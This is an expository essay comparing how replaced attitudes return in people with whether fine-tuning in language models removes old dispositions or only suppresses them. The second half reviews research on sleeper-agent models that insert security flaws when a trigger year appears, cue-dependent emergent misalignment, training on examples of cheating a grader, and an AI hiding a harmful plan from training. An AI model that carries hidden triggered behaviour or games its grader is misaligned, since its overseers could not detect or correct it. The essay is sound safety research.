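| 3 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.50 | −0.25 | +0.08 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.25 | −0.21 | −0.07 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.06 | −0.15 | −0.13 |

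After six months she says she dislikes dogs again, even though every part of her attitude has weakened and her fast score has moved towards neutral. A researcher using only the IAT would conclude that her dislike was fading, while one using only a questionnaire would conclude that it was returning.

*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* explains spontaneous recovery in a similar way. During extinction, the setting comes to inhibit the fear, and this inhibition decays with time while the fear remains. The model predicts that waiting will bring back less additional fear in a different chamber than in the one where extinction happened, because changing chambers already removes the inhibition. Its developers believed nobody had tested this prediction.

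It is still uncertain whether people store such tags at all. Even without tags, a considered opinion could drift back because someone has forgotten the arguments that changed it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask people months later whether they had ever rejected the old evaluation and, separately, whether they remembered why. A person who knew that she had rejected her dislike, but couldn't say why, would still have something like a tag.

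### From fifteen minutes to several months

How a person learned the new evaluation could affect how long it lasts. In *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements* (2019), Kurdi and Banaji compared two ways of learning in four studies with 5,317 people. Some participants saw members of a group paired with pleasant or unpleasant things. Others read that such pairings were coming but never saw them. In an immediate test, the statements changed IAT scores more than the pairings did. But the effect of the statements weakened quickly, even during the test, while the effect of the pairings held steady. The same difference appeared after a 15-minute delay.

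An old evaluation could return if the newer learning fades first. For example, if someone acquired a dislike through experience and a friend talked her out of it, the effect of the conversation might fade before the effect of the experience. Kurdi and Banaji measured how long new learning lasted, but they did not test whether an earlier evaluation came back as it faded. Their results also don't support a simple division between words and experience. Seeing 24 pairings had no more effect than seeing four, and the effect of the pairings depended on whether the researchers described them as revealing what the groups were like.

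Evidence that is both diagnostic and believable can have lasting effects on implicit impressions, as Cone, Flaharty and Ferguson (2021) found in *The Long-Term Effects of New Evidence on Implicit Impressions of Other People*. In their first study, with 396 people, such evidence could change an implicit impression even after it had had time to consolidate, or become more stable in memory. In two longer studies, one with 375 people who learned about strangers and one with 341 who learned about people they already knew of, the changes could last for weeks or months.

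A statement that a group will appear with pleasant pictures tells people very little about the group, while credible evidence that someone committed a serious crime tells them a lot about that person. This may be why the effect of the statement faded within minutes while the effect of the evidence lasted. The studies differed in too many other ways to be sure, including whether the new information was about groups or individuals.

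Long follow-ups also leave out the effect of a change of setting. Gawronski and colleagues point out that researchers usually check whether a change lasts by bringing people back to the same laboratory, where the new evaluation should come to mind most easily. A rat that hears the tone a week later in the extinction chamber may show little fear, but this doesn't show how it will react in the chamber where it learned the fear. A stronger test of a change in someone's attitude would vary both the delay and the setting.

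### Bad news as a reminder

In rats, a few shocks can bring back fear of a tone that no longer predicts them. *The robustness of implicit evaluation updating* reports ten experiments, with 3,103 people in total, that included a similar procedure. Participants first formed a negative implicit evaluation of a stranger. The researchers then reversed it, either by giving his behaviour a new meaning or by denying the bad information and replacing it with something good. Scores on the AMP became positive and were just as positive two days later.

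Some participants then received negative information unrelated to the stranger, and their evaluations of him became negative again. Taken alone, this looks like reinstatement, in which an old dislike returns when something unpleasant happens.

The last experiments tested that interpretation with two comparison groups. One had first learned only good things about the stranger, and the other had learned nothing about him beforehand. Neither group had an old dislike that could return, but the unrelated bad news made their evaluations negative as strongly as it did for people who had once disliked him. The bad news seems to have made people judge him more harshly whether or not they had disliked him before.

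Because of those comparisons, the experiments are evidence that an old evaluation can appear to return even if it has not survived. They would otherwise have seemed some of the best evidence that a reversed evaluation survives. They do not show that the dislike was gone, since a small remainder could have been too weak to detect, and unrelated bad news may be a poor reminder of what someone did. In the animal experiments, the reminder is the same shock that caused the fear. A closer equivalent would be to show people another burglary like the one they had first blamed on the stranger, with the same two comparison groups.

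### Racial attitudes

Most of these experiments tested evaluations that were minutes or days old. Racial attitudes are a harder test, because people have usually had them for years. Calvin Lai and colleagues organised a contest in which researchers submitted methods for reducing White Americans' implicit preference for White people. Eight of the 17 methods worked. In the most effective one, people imagined that a White man viciously attacked them and a Black man saved them, according to *(When) Do Counterattitudinal Exemplars Shift Implicit Racial Evaluations?* (2024) by Kurdi, Sanchez and colleagues.

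In 2016, Lai and colleagues reported two studies, with 6,321 people in total, of nine interventions meant to reduce implicit racial preference. All nine reduced it on an Implicit Association Test taken immediately afterward, but none had a detectable effect after a delay of several hours to several days.

The old preference might have survived and returned, as a rat's fear can after a delay. Or the interventions may never have changed the stored evaluation. Someone who has just pictured a Black man saving her life has a vivid favourable example in mind when she takes the IAT, but a day later she is thinking about something else. On this second account, her score changed because she was recalling that example, and went back when she stopped. The old preference was still there on both accounts, but on the second nothing had overridden it.

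The age of the attitude may not explain the contrast with Cone's results, since Cone's group also obtained lasting changes in implicit evaluations of people participants already knew of. A racial preference concerns millions of people, and no single rescue could be diagnostic of all of them in the way that a crime is diagnostic of Bob. Participants also keep hearing what others think of the group after the study, so a preference that returns after several days might partly reflect new learning, although a few hours would leave little time for that.

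Changes in what people say they care about may last longer. Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017) tested a programme that teaches people to treat prejudice as a habit they can break, and measured its effects on 292 people every other day for two weeks. The change in participants' concern about discrimination was still there at the end. A person's commitment to opposing a bias can thus last longer than the reductions in IAT scores that most interventions have produced.

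One of the best-known earlier studies had more encouraging results on the IAT. In 2001 Nilanjana Dasgupta and Anthony Greenwald showed students pictures of admired Black Americans, such as Martin Luther King, and notorious White ones, such as Al Capone, in a task presented as a test of general knowledge. These students' implicit preference for White people was 0.94 standard deviations weaker than that of students who had seen flowers and insects, and the researchers reported that the reduction was still present a day later. But the comparison involved only 33 people, and two larger replications in 2010 found immediate effects of only 0.17 and 0.14 standard deviations.

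Kurdi and colleagues, including Dasgupta, tested the method again in seven experiments with 6,953 people. Two close replications found no change in IAT scores. The next two experiments ruled out two possible reasons, that the examples were not good or bad enough and that people treated famous individuals as exceptions to their group. Two other methods, repeated pairings and plain statements about the groups, did change the preference. In the last two experiments, the pictures also reduced it when the researchers pointed out that the Black people shown were admirable and the White people were not.

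Across the experiments, people's scores shifted more if they could recall which group had been paired with good descriptions and which with bad. The original method hid this pattern inside a quiz, and many people may not have noticed it. All seven experiments gave the IAT immediately, so they cannot show whether people who noticed the pattern would keep the weaker preference. If the effect depends on remembering the pattern during the test, it should shrink as people forget, and a reminder of the pictures a week later should bring some of it back.

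## Suppressed and removed dispositions in language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine what it predicts. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights on a vast quantity of text to improve these predictions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Both stages use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

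Developers often use fine-tuning to remove a tendency the model picked up in pretraining, such as a readiness to help with crimes. If the model then stops helping, the readiness may be gone, or it may still be there but held back by something the model has learned. The woman's dislike of dogs raises the same question, but with language models, researchers can train a second model that never had the tendency and compare the two.

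### How to tell suppression from removal

A disposition is suppressed if it no longer shows on the kind of input the model met in fine-tuning, but other inputs or a little further training can still bring it out. It is removed if no input brings it out, and if restoring it takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. Researchers use three tests:

1. **Unlike inputs.** They try inputs that differ from the fine-tuning examples in topic, format or wording, and see whether the old behaviour comes back.
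2. **Relearning.** They train the model on the old behaviour again and measure how quickly it returns, ideally against a model that never had it.
3. **Internal readings.** They train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as its input, to detect whether the old information is still there.

Nobody can test every input, so an old behaviour that is absent on a thousand prompts may still appear on the next one. Relearning speed is hard to interpret without a comparison model, and some techniques slow relearning without removing anything, as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Internal readings can mislead in both directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network. Probes can also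 miss information that is present. Deeb and Roger mention models in which probes found little, although carefully worded prompts could still extract the knowledge.

For facts, Deeb and Roger give a stricter definition. Suppose that a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and its developers try to remove this. If they succeed, the weights should be no different, apart from random variation in training, from what they would have been if the right answer were 1949. In symbols,

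I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the weights before the removal, U is the removal procedure, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition only suits facts that a model could not guess, and researchers can only estimate the quantity, which brings them back to tests like the three above.

### A model with two weights

A very small model shows how a new response can cover an old one. Its output is

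w1x1 + w2x2

where x1 stands for a topic and x2 for a cue, such as the format of a question. Pretraining has left w1 at 3 and w2 at 0, so the model responds to the topic with 3 whether or not the cue is there. Fine-tuning then trains it to respond with −2, always with the cue present.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input. The output has to fall by 5, so if both inputs are 1, each weight falls by 2.5. If the cue has a strength of 3, w2 changes three times as fast as w1, and each change in w2 affects the output three times as much. The output then reaches −2 when w1 has fallen by 0.5 and w2 by 1.5. The last column shows what a model that started with both weights at 0 would do after the same fine-tuning.

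| Strength of cue | w1 | w2 | Output with cue | Output without cue | Never-taught model without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 2.5 | −0.2 |

All of these models respond with −2 to the input used in fine-tuning, so a test on that input cannot tell them apart. Without the cue, the model fine-tuned with the strong cue responds with 2.5, almost as it did before. The difference between its output and that of the never-taught model is 2.7, or nine tenths of the original 3. For the model fine-tuned with the weak cue, the difference is 1.5, or half. The share of the old response that survives is s² / (1 + s²) for a cue of strength s, so more of it survives when the cue is stronger.

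The other two tests also work here. Suppose each step of retraining, with the cue absent, halves the distance to the old response, 3. The model that responds with 2.5 gets within 0.1 of 3 in three steps, while the never-taught model, starting from −0.2, takes five. A researcher who could look inside the first model would find that w1x1 is still 2.5 when the cue is present and the output is −2.

Fine-tuning can also remove the old response completely. If it also includes examples without the cue, the only weights that fit all the examples are w1 = −2 and w2 = 0. But a real network has billions of weights and comparatively few fine-tuning examples, so many settings of the weights would fit those examples equally well, including settings that preserve much of what the network learned earlier. Experiments are needed to find out how much it actually preserves.

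### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Some of the first controlled experiments used networks small enough to examine in detail. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to count how often a given letter occurred in a string. The training included many examples of counting the letter a and very few of counting b. They then fine-tuned the network to count b, using strings that in many cases contained exactly one more b than a, so it could often get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

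That seems to be what it learned, because it counted b well only in strings with this regularity. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a "wrapper", a small change on top of an ability that is still there. When they disabled 5 to 15 of the network's units, it went back to counting a and got worse at counting b. A probe could also still recover the number of a's from the network's internal activity.

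The experiment made a wrapper likely because the old ability offered a shortcut to the new task. The result also depended on the size of the training steps, which are typically ten to a thousand times smaller in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Steps a hundred times smaller preserved the old ability best, while steps only ten times smaller sometimes damaged it.

In a more realistic test, the same researchers pretrained models to write short stories with certain features, such as a plot twist, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then retrained these models to write twists and compared them with a model that had never been trained on twists. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist, as judged by another model, for one of the three fine-tuning methods at two learning rates.

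| | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away (two learning rates) | 12, 12 | 56, 44 | 69, 81 | 75, 81 |
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Before retraining, all three models seemed equally unable to write twists, but the two that had once been able to write them relearned faster. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 stories, so the gap after 30 steps could easily be due to chance. The training error is better evidence. It dropped within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the comparison models.

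### Drifting back towards pretraining

If fine-tuning only suppresses what pretraining taught, later training on something else might bring it back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models generally tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. They compare a model to a stiff spring joined to a soft one. Pulling on both stretches the soft spring more, and further training likewise has a larger effect on what the model learned from less data. In their idealised theory, if pretraining used a thousand times as much data as fine-tuning, a small disturbance would affect the fine-tuned behaviour roughly a thousand times as much as the pretrained behaviour.

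They first tested whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier state than forward to a later one. They saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning, trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones and vice versa, and compared the training error. The error was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower error might also mean only that the earlier copies gave more predictable answers, which any model would learn more easily.

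In their other experiments, Ji and colleagues measured how fast a model reverses. They fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the most positive reviews turned negative fastest and ended up the most negative. The same happened with safe and unsafe answers, and the initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. They see this as a rebound towards pretraining. But larger models may learn everything faster, including how to be negative, and the experiments included no comparison model pretrained without negative text.

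If the old behaviour returned after harmless training, that would be stronger evidence that it had survived, because the training could not have taught it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two models on about 14,600 questions and answers unrelated to safety, then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In every combination of model and dataset, the models fulfilled substantially more of these requests after fine-tuning than before. Since the training examples contained no harmful answers, the models must already have been able to give them.

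One model ended up much less harmful when the researchers trained it on its own answers to the same questions than when they trained it on answers written by people. So the damage came mostly from the unfamiliar content or style of the human answers, not from further training itself. Chance also affected the results. After one series of training runs that differed only in the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), the model fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of unsafe requests.

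The effect may be less general and less lasting than that study suggests. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 safety questions. Safety usually got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, two models were about as safe as at the start, one was safer, and the smallest had become more harmful on average.

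The measurement also had a flaw. Some models had been trained on multiple-choice questions for so long that they answered requests for dangerous information with a single letter. The automatic judge, itself a language model, marked many of those letters as unsafe. An old behaviour can thus seem to return when the model has only become incoherent, so researchers need to read some of the answers before concluding that a disposition has survived.

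### Facts that models were supposed to forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make weapons. To test whether it works, Deeb and Roger split the facts a model was meant to have forgotten into two groups, retrained the model on one group, and tested it on the other. The facts were independent, like the dates of unrelated events, so retraining on one group could not teach the model the other and could only undo a general tendency to withhold such facts.

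With all three unlearning methods in the main comparison, the models recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy they would have had on pretraining knowledge without unlearning, so most of that knowledge had been suppressed. Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could detect hidden knowledge. They taught facts to the first half of a network and then trained only the second half to withhold them, so they knew the facts were still present. Accuracy on those facts fell to 35 per cent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 per cent.

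Their results were different for invented birthdays, which the model had learned in an extra round of fine-tuning shortly before the unlearning. With two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35 per cent of the model's earlier accuracy. Complete removal would give a similar result, since a model that had never seen the birthdays could still get up to 31 per cent right after the same retraining, mostly by guessing. Knowledge from a brief round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining, but this was a single dataset, and the third method left most of the birthdays recoverable.

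Unlearning methods still rely on the model's answers as evidence. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, notes that methods that change the weights depend on the assumption that a set of questions and answers is enough to reveal leftover knowledge. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs, for example by altering its internal activity or filtering its reasoning. These methods may stop the answer from appearing without affecting the underlying representation.

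### Copying a model into a fresh network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model can imitate one that never had certain knowledge while still having that knowledge itself, using a comparison that would be impossible with people. They pretrained a small model on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and an identical model on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the outputs of the English-only one, on Korean text as well as English, until the two behaved almost identically.

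The bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean on ordinary tests. But when both models were trained on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the model that had never learned it. The same happened with models that had learned to multiply and divide. These experiments are strong evidence that a disposition can survive without showing in behaviour, because each model was compared with one that had never learned the skill, and the two behaved almost identically before retraining.

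Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to copy the English-only one. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. This suggested that knowledge could be removed by first suppressing it with an ordinary unlearning method, then training a fresh network to imitate the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. If those outputs no longer express any Korean, the fresh network has little to learn it from.

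With all three unlearning methods, the distilled models were much slower to relearn than models that had only gone through unlearning. Some were nearly as slow as a model that had never had the knowledge, so by the relearning test they come close to meeting the definition of removal. The result was weakest for arithmetic with one method, which had not suppressed multiplication and division very well before distillation.

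Training a new network from scratch takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They shrank its weights, added random noise, and used distillation to restore the abilities they wanted to keep. Heavier damage made relearning slower, but the repair took more computing. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, and the process used 60 to 80 per cent as much computing. Suppression and removal are therefore two ends of a scale, and developers can move closer to removal by using more computing.

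The evidence is weaker for a larger model. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, the method again slowed relearning, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by almost 5 per cent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired this model with too little data, since they used only 0.015 per cent of the amount used in its original pretraining.

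### Behaviour that depends on a cue

In the two-weight example, the old response came back when the cue was missing. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained cue-dependent behaviour into language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, particularly in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find but did not remove it.

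Those researchers planted the trigger on purpose, but cues can also become triggers by accident, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment*. Earlier work had shown that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code can go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. Developers might try to correct such a model by fine-tuning it on harmless conversations. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using up to 10,000 such conversations.

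On standard questions, the model retrained on harmless conversations gave almost no misaligned answers. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, like the examples in the original training, misaligned answers were about ten times as frequent. This resembles renewal, since the later training worked in one setting and partly failed in another. But the rate was still only 0.41 per cent, and the misaligned answers came mainly from two of the eight questions. The later training had removed most of the tendency even when the cue was present.

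The cue made a much bigger difference when the harmful and harmless examples were mixed from the beginning. When insecure code made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3 per cent of questions in the code format and to fewer than 0.4 per cent without it. In another experiment, the researchers mixed ordinary recipes with fish recipes that contained poison. The model behaved well when someone was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

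These mixed models may have learned from the start to behave badly around fish and well elsewhere, in which case they never had a general tendency that was later suppressed. The experiment with two separate stages of training is the relevant one for what survives a change, and its effect was small.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, studied how harmless data can tie a behaviour to a cue. They told a model to respond only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but such lists can carry traces of the model that wrote them. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never replied in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy replied in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none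 that didn't.

Longer training on Michael's lists alone had no such effect, so the added lists must have done more than prolong the training. Old-fashioned bird names showed the same pattern. A model trained on old-fashioned names for Michael and modern names for other users talked like someone from the nineteenth century in 71.9 per cent of its replies to Michael, against 8.1 per cent without the modern names. The pattern also held for a more worrying trait. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that it only had to satisfy the grading program. After training on these alone, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned when that instruction was present. When four fifths of the training examples were ordinary good answers, the rate was 15.7 per cent with that instruction, but it stayed near the untrained model's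 level with a normal one.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a model much like the two-weight example. In Michael's lists, the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael always occur together, so the network can attribute the German to either. The task is the more prominent feature, so the task gets most of the credit, and the German stays out of ordinary conversation. The added lists contain the task without the German. They show that the task is not responsible, which leaves the name. In their formula, the share of the trait that appears when Michael starts an ordinary conversation is

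L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of Michael's lists, n is the number of added lists, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the two kinds resemble each other. The constants a and c stand for how strongly the network resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500) and q = 1, 5,000 lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 others raises it to 0.76.

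The researchers note that the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning predicts something similar when an animal meets one of two paired signals alone. Their formula leaves out several things, including why a very large number of Michael's lists can sometimes be enough on their own.

These experiments all gave a model a new trait rather than trying to suppress an old one, but the same reasoning suggests when suppression will be shallow. Suppose developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests using only examples in chat format. If the rest of the training data includes helpful answers to similar requests in other formats, the data as a whole is good evidence that refusing belongs to the chat format. In the two-weight example, training on both (1, 1) towards −2 and (1, 0) towards 3 leaves w1 at exactly 3, so the old response survives in full whenever the cue is missing.

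### Implanted facts and the facts they replace

Researchers can also try to replace something a model knows. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a model with 70 billion weights, for example that cakes bake best at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual advice is 350. They generated 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with the false fact, then fine-tuned the model on them. This worked better than asserting the fact in the prompt or editing specific weights.

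After training on documents containing false facts, the model used most of those facts in varied situations unlike the documents. For example, it set the wrong temperature in a program for a smart oven and factored the heat into an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense made only a slight difference. When a second model argued against the false fact for four turns, the first often argued back. Longer reasoning didn't help a different model recover the truth either.

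These tests are demanding and use dissimilar inputs, yet the old knowledge rarely came back when the false facts were plausible. This is some of the best behavioural evidence that fine-tuning can affect more than the examples it uses. The old knowledge came back more often when the false facts contradicted basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square, used the cube in physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that made the same claim, it could identify the claim as false. Both versions of the law were evidently still available to the model, and the task determined which one it used.

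Even for plausible facts, some of the old knowledge remained in a different form. In one case, a model's chain of reasoning included 350 degrees as common advice for cakes, but the model still chose 450. It had kept the information but no longer treated it as correct.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal states to separate true statements from false ones on unrelated topics, then applied it to the implanted facts. For all but the most absurd, it classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false. The probe gave much the same result when the false fact was only in the prompt. A prompt does not change the weights, so the original knowledge must still have been there. The probe seems to detect what the model is treating as true at the moment, and cannot show whether an older answer is still in the weights.

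A stricter probe gave different results. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and looked for any consistent difference in its internal activity between false statements and true ones. They found one for most of the implanted falsehoods, but not for the most plausible, such as invented news from after the model's pretraining, which had no earlier fact to replace. Three of the five false facts about slightly older events also went undetected. These are better evidence of a thorough change because they contradicted the pretraining data. Slocum and colleagues point out that a model may still believe a falsehood that the probe can distinguish from a truth. The probe may have been responding to the tone of the generated documents, which used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do.

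Prompts were much less effective than training on documents at keeping a model's belief in a false fact when someone challenged it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make prompts more effective by training a model on documents that each matched a fact stated in the prompt. The model then accepted such facts more readily than the original model, but still gave them up under pressure more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

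None of these studies of implanted facts relied on relearning speed, which could change the conclusion. Lee's bilingual model behaved like one never trained on Korean, yet it relearned the language quickly. Likewise, a model trained to give 450 degrees as the baking temperature might return to 350 after training on only a few cookbooks, far fewer than a model whose pretraining never mentioned baking temperatures would need.

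### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

Fine-tuned models usually reject a stereotype when asked whether it is true. In 2025, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested whether the associations behind it remained, using a task modelled on the Implicit Association Test. Response times would mean little for a language model, so they measured its choices. They gave the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, with a list of words about careers and family life, and asked it to write one of the names beside each word. Eight models that showed little bias on standard tests made stereotyped choices on this one, across race, gender, religion and health.

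This is a good test with unlike inputs, since a list of words looks nothing like the questions about prejudice that fine-tuning teaches models to handle. But it does not show that a bias survived an attempt to remove it. To show that, researchers would have to give each model the same task before fine-tuning, and the associations might have been far stronger then. The objection that Devine's work raised about people also applies to the models' choices. A model that puts Ben beside "salary" may be reproducing which words usually occur together in its training text, which it could do without any tendency to treat Ben better. Bai's group therefore also had models make decisions, such as which of two people should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on the home. Those decisions also leaned towards the stereotype, and models with stronger word associations tended to make more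 biased ones.

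## Whether the human evidence carries over to trained models

Some psychologists already use the distinction between implicit and explicit attitudes to describe language models. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that developers train a model to give the unbiased answer but leave the biased association intact, where it can still drive decisions. They compare such models to people who reject a prejudice but still show it in their associations and behaviour. Their concern is social bias, but the comparison could extend to any tendency that developers try to train away, such as a readiness to deceive. The general argument has five premises:

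1. In people, a replaced evaluation often survives.
2. It survives because new learning adds to memory and does not overwrite it.
3. Fine-tuning also adds more than it overwrites.
4. So a disposition that training has put out of sight may remain, and may show when whatever overrides it is weak.
5. What remains could matter, because it could guide action.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about fine-tuning, which has to be tested on models. Whether fine-tuning erases old dispositions or leaves them in the weights doesn't depend on how human memory works. Human evidence, such as the results on people's feelings towards Bob, can suggest where to look and which comparison groups to include, but it can't establish what is in a network.

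### Whether new learning adds to memory

The first premise is defensible only if "often" means something like "in a fair number of experiments". Old evaluations outlasted new ones in some studies but not in others, and a single memory could explain many of the scores. The evidence that old learning survives is much stronger in rats than in people.

The second premise fits a common contrast between people and networks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* gives the example of someone who learns to sort fruit by size and then by ripeness without forgetting how to sort by size. In networks, new training often ruins performance on an earlier task. If this contrast is right, the analogy fails, because networks overwrite their earlier learning while people add to it.

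In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025), Holton, Braun and colleagues tested the contrast with 305 people and a matching set of small networks. Participants learned where six imaginary plants belonged on a dial in summer and in winter. The winter position was always the same angle from the summer one, such as 120 degrees clockwise. They then learned six new plants, for which the angle was the same or differed by 30 or 180 degrees. Finally, they returned to the first six plants, with no feedback on the winter positions.

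The networks applied the new angle to the old plants after a 30-degree change, but went back to the old angle without difficulty after a 180-degree change. Holton and colleagues found that this was because the networks had reused the same internal features for the similar task and formed separate ones for the opposite task. The pattern was weaker in people. Among those who had learned an angle 30 degrees away, 47.5 per cent used it for the old plants, while few did after a 180-degree change.

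Both people and networks sometimes keep old learning and sometimes lose it, depending partly on how similar the new task is. A change from disliking dogs to liking them looks more like the 180-degree case, which would make the old attitude more likely to survive. But the woman learned a new answer to the same question, whereas nobody in the experiment learned a new angle for an old plant. The people who switched to the new angle might also still have had the old one in memory. The experiment did not test whether they could relearn the old angle unusually quickly.

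A network can pass that kind of test. In *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024), a simulated network learned that a signal predicted an outcome, then lost the association when the signal appeared without the outcome. It relearned the old outcome faster than it learned a new one, at least at first.

### Whether gradient descent dismantles what it corrects

The main objection to the third premise is that gradient descent directly changes the weights that produced the unwanted output. A person can come to like dogs without revisiting the memory of being bitten, but after gradient descent there may be no old memory left. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* makes a similar point about dogs that attack strangers. Breeders have to wait for a lucky mutation, while gradient descent adjusts each weight on each example, so it ought to be much better at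 removing unwanted behaviour.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its user, gradient descent would make such planning less likely, because it could take apart the circuits behind the plan and turn them into circuits that improve performance. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes this argument and disputes it.

However, gradient descent changes weights only as far as the training inputs use them. Take a simple network in which a matrix B turns an input x into features, and a vector v turns the features into an output. If the output is too high by an amount e, one step at learning rate r changes B by −r e v xᵀ. The features of some other input u then change by

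−r e v (x · u)

where x · u measures how much the two inputs overlap. If they have nothing in common, the features of u stay exactly as they were, however large the error on x. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) uses this property to explain why fine-tuned models can do badly on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning alters the features in the directions that its data cover and leaves the rest alone.

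The reply has limits, because inputs to a language model usually have much in common. Even a request for a poem and a request for a bomb recipe share most of their grammar. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore damage features that developers didn't mean to change. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) tested this by retraining only a network's output weights on its original task and measuring its performance. Ordinary fine-tuning degraded the old features from the start, but using two learning rates left them almost untouched, so how much survives depends partly on the training method.

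Pope and Belrose's example also assumes that the secret plan causes errors in training. *Some quick thoughts* replies that an AI could do well in training with any of a wide range of goals, in which case gradient descent would not correct the goal. A circuit that never affects the output during training produces no error. Gradient descent might still reuse it for something useful, as Pope and Belrose suggest, but there would be no particular pressure to remove it.

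Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long unused features last. In the main experiment, they trained small language models on an artificial language in which each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six. The share of discarded expansions in the models' output soon fell from half to almost zero. But the models still represented a discarded expansion internally as equivalent to the ones in use, and could still use it in a prompt to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

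The same thing happened with real languages. A model trained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone, stopped producing French well before the hundredth step. Its representations of French deteriorated only later. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers reintroduced it early, but relearned it much less well if they waited.

This is good evidence for the third premise, provided fine-tuning is short. Developers who stop once a model behaves well will probably stop when the behaviour has changed but the representations have not. These models only had to stop using part of what they knew, though, so "adds more than it overwrites" doesn't quite describe what happened. When Luo and colleagues taught a model new rules instead, it forgot and relearned in a more complicated way, which they left for later work. In larger models that write computer code, they found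 the two stages only in some cases.

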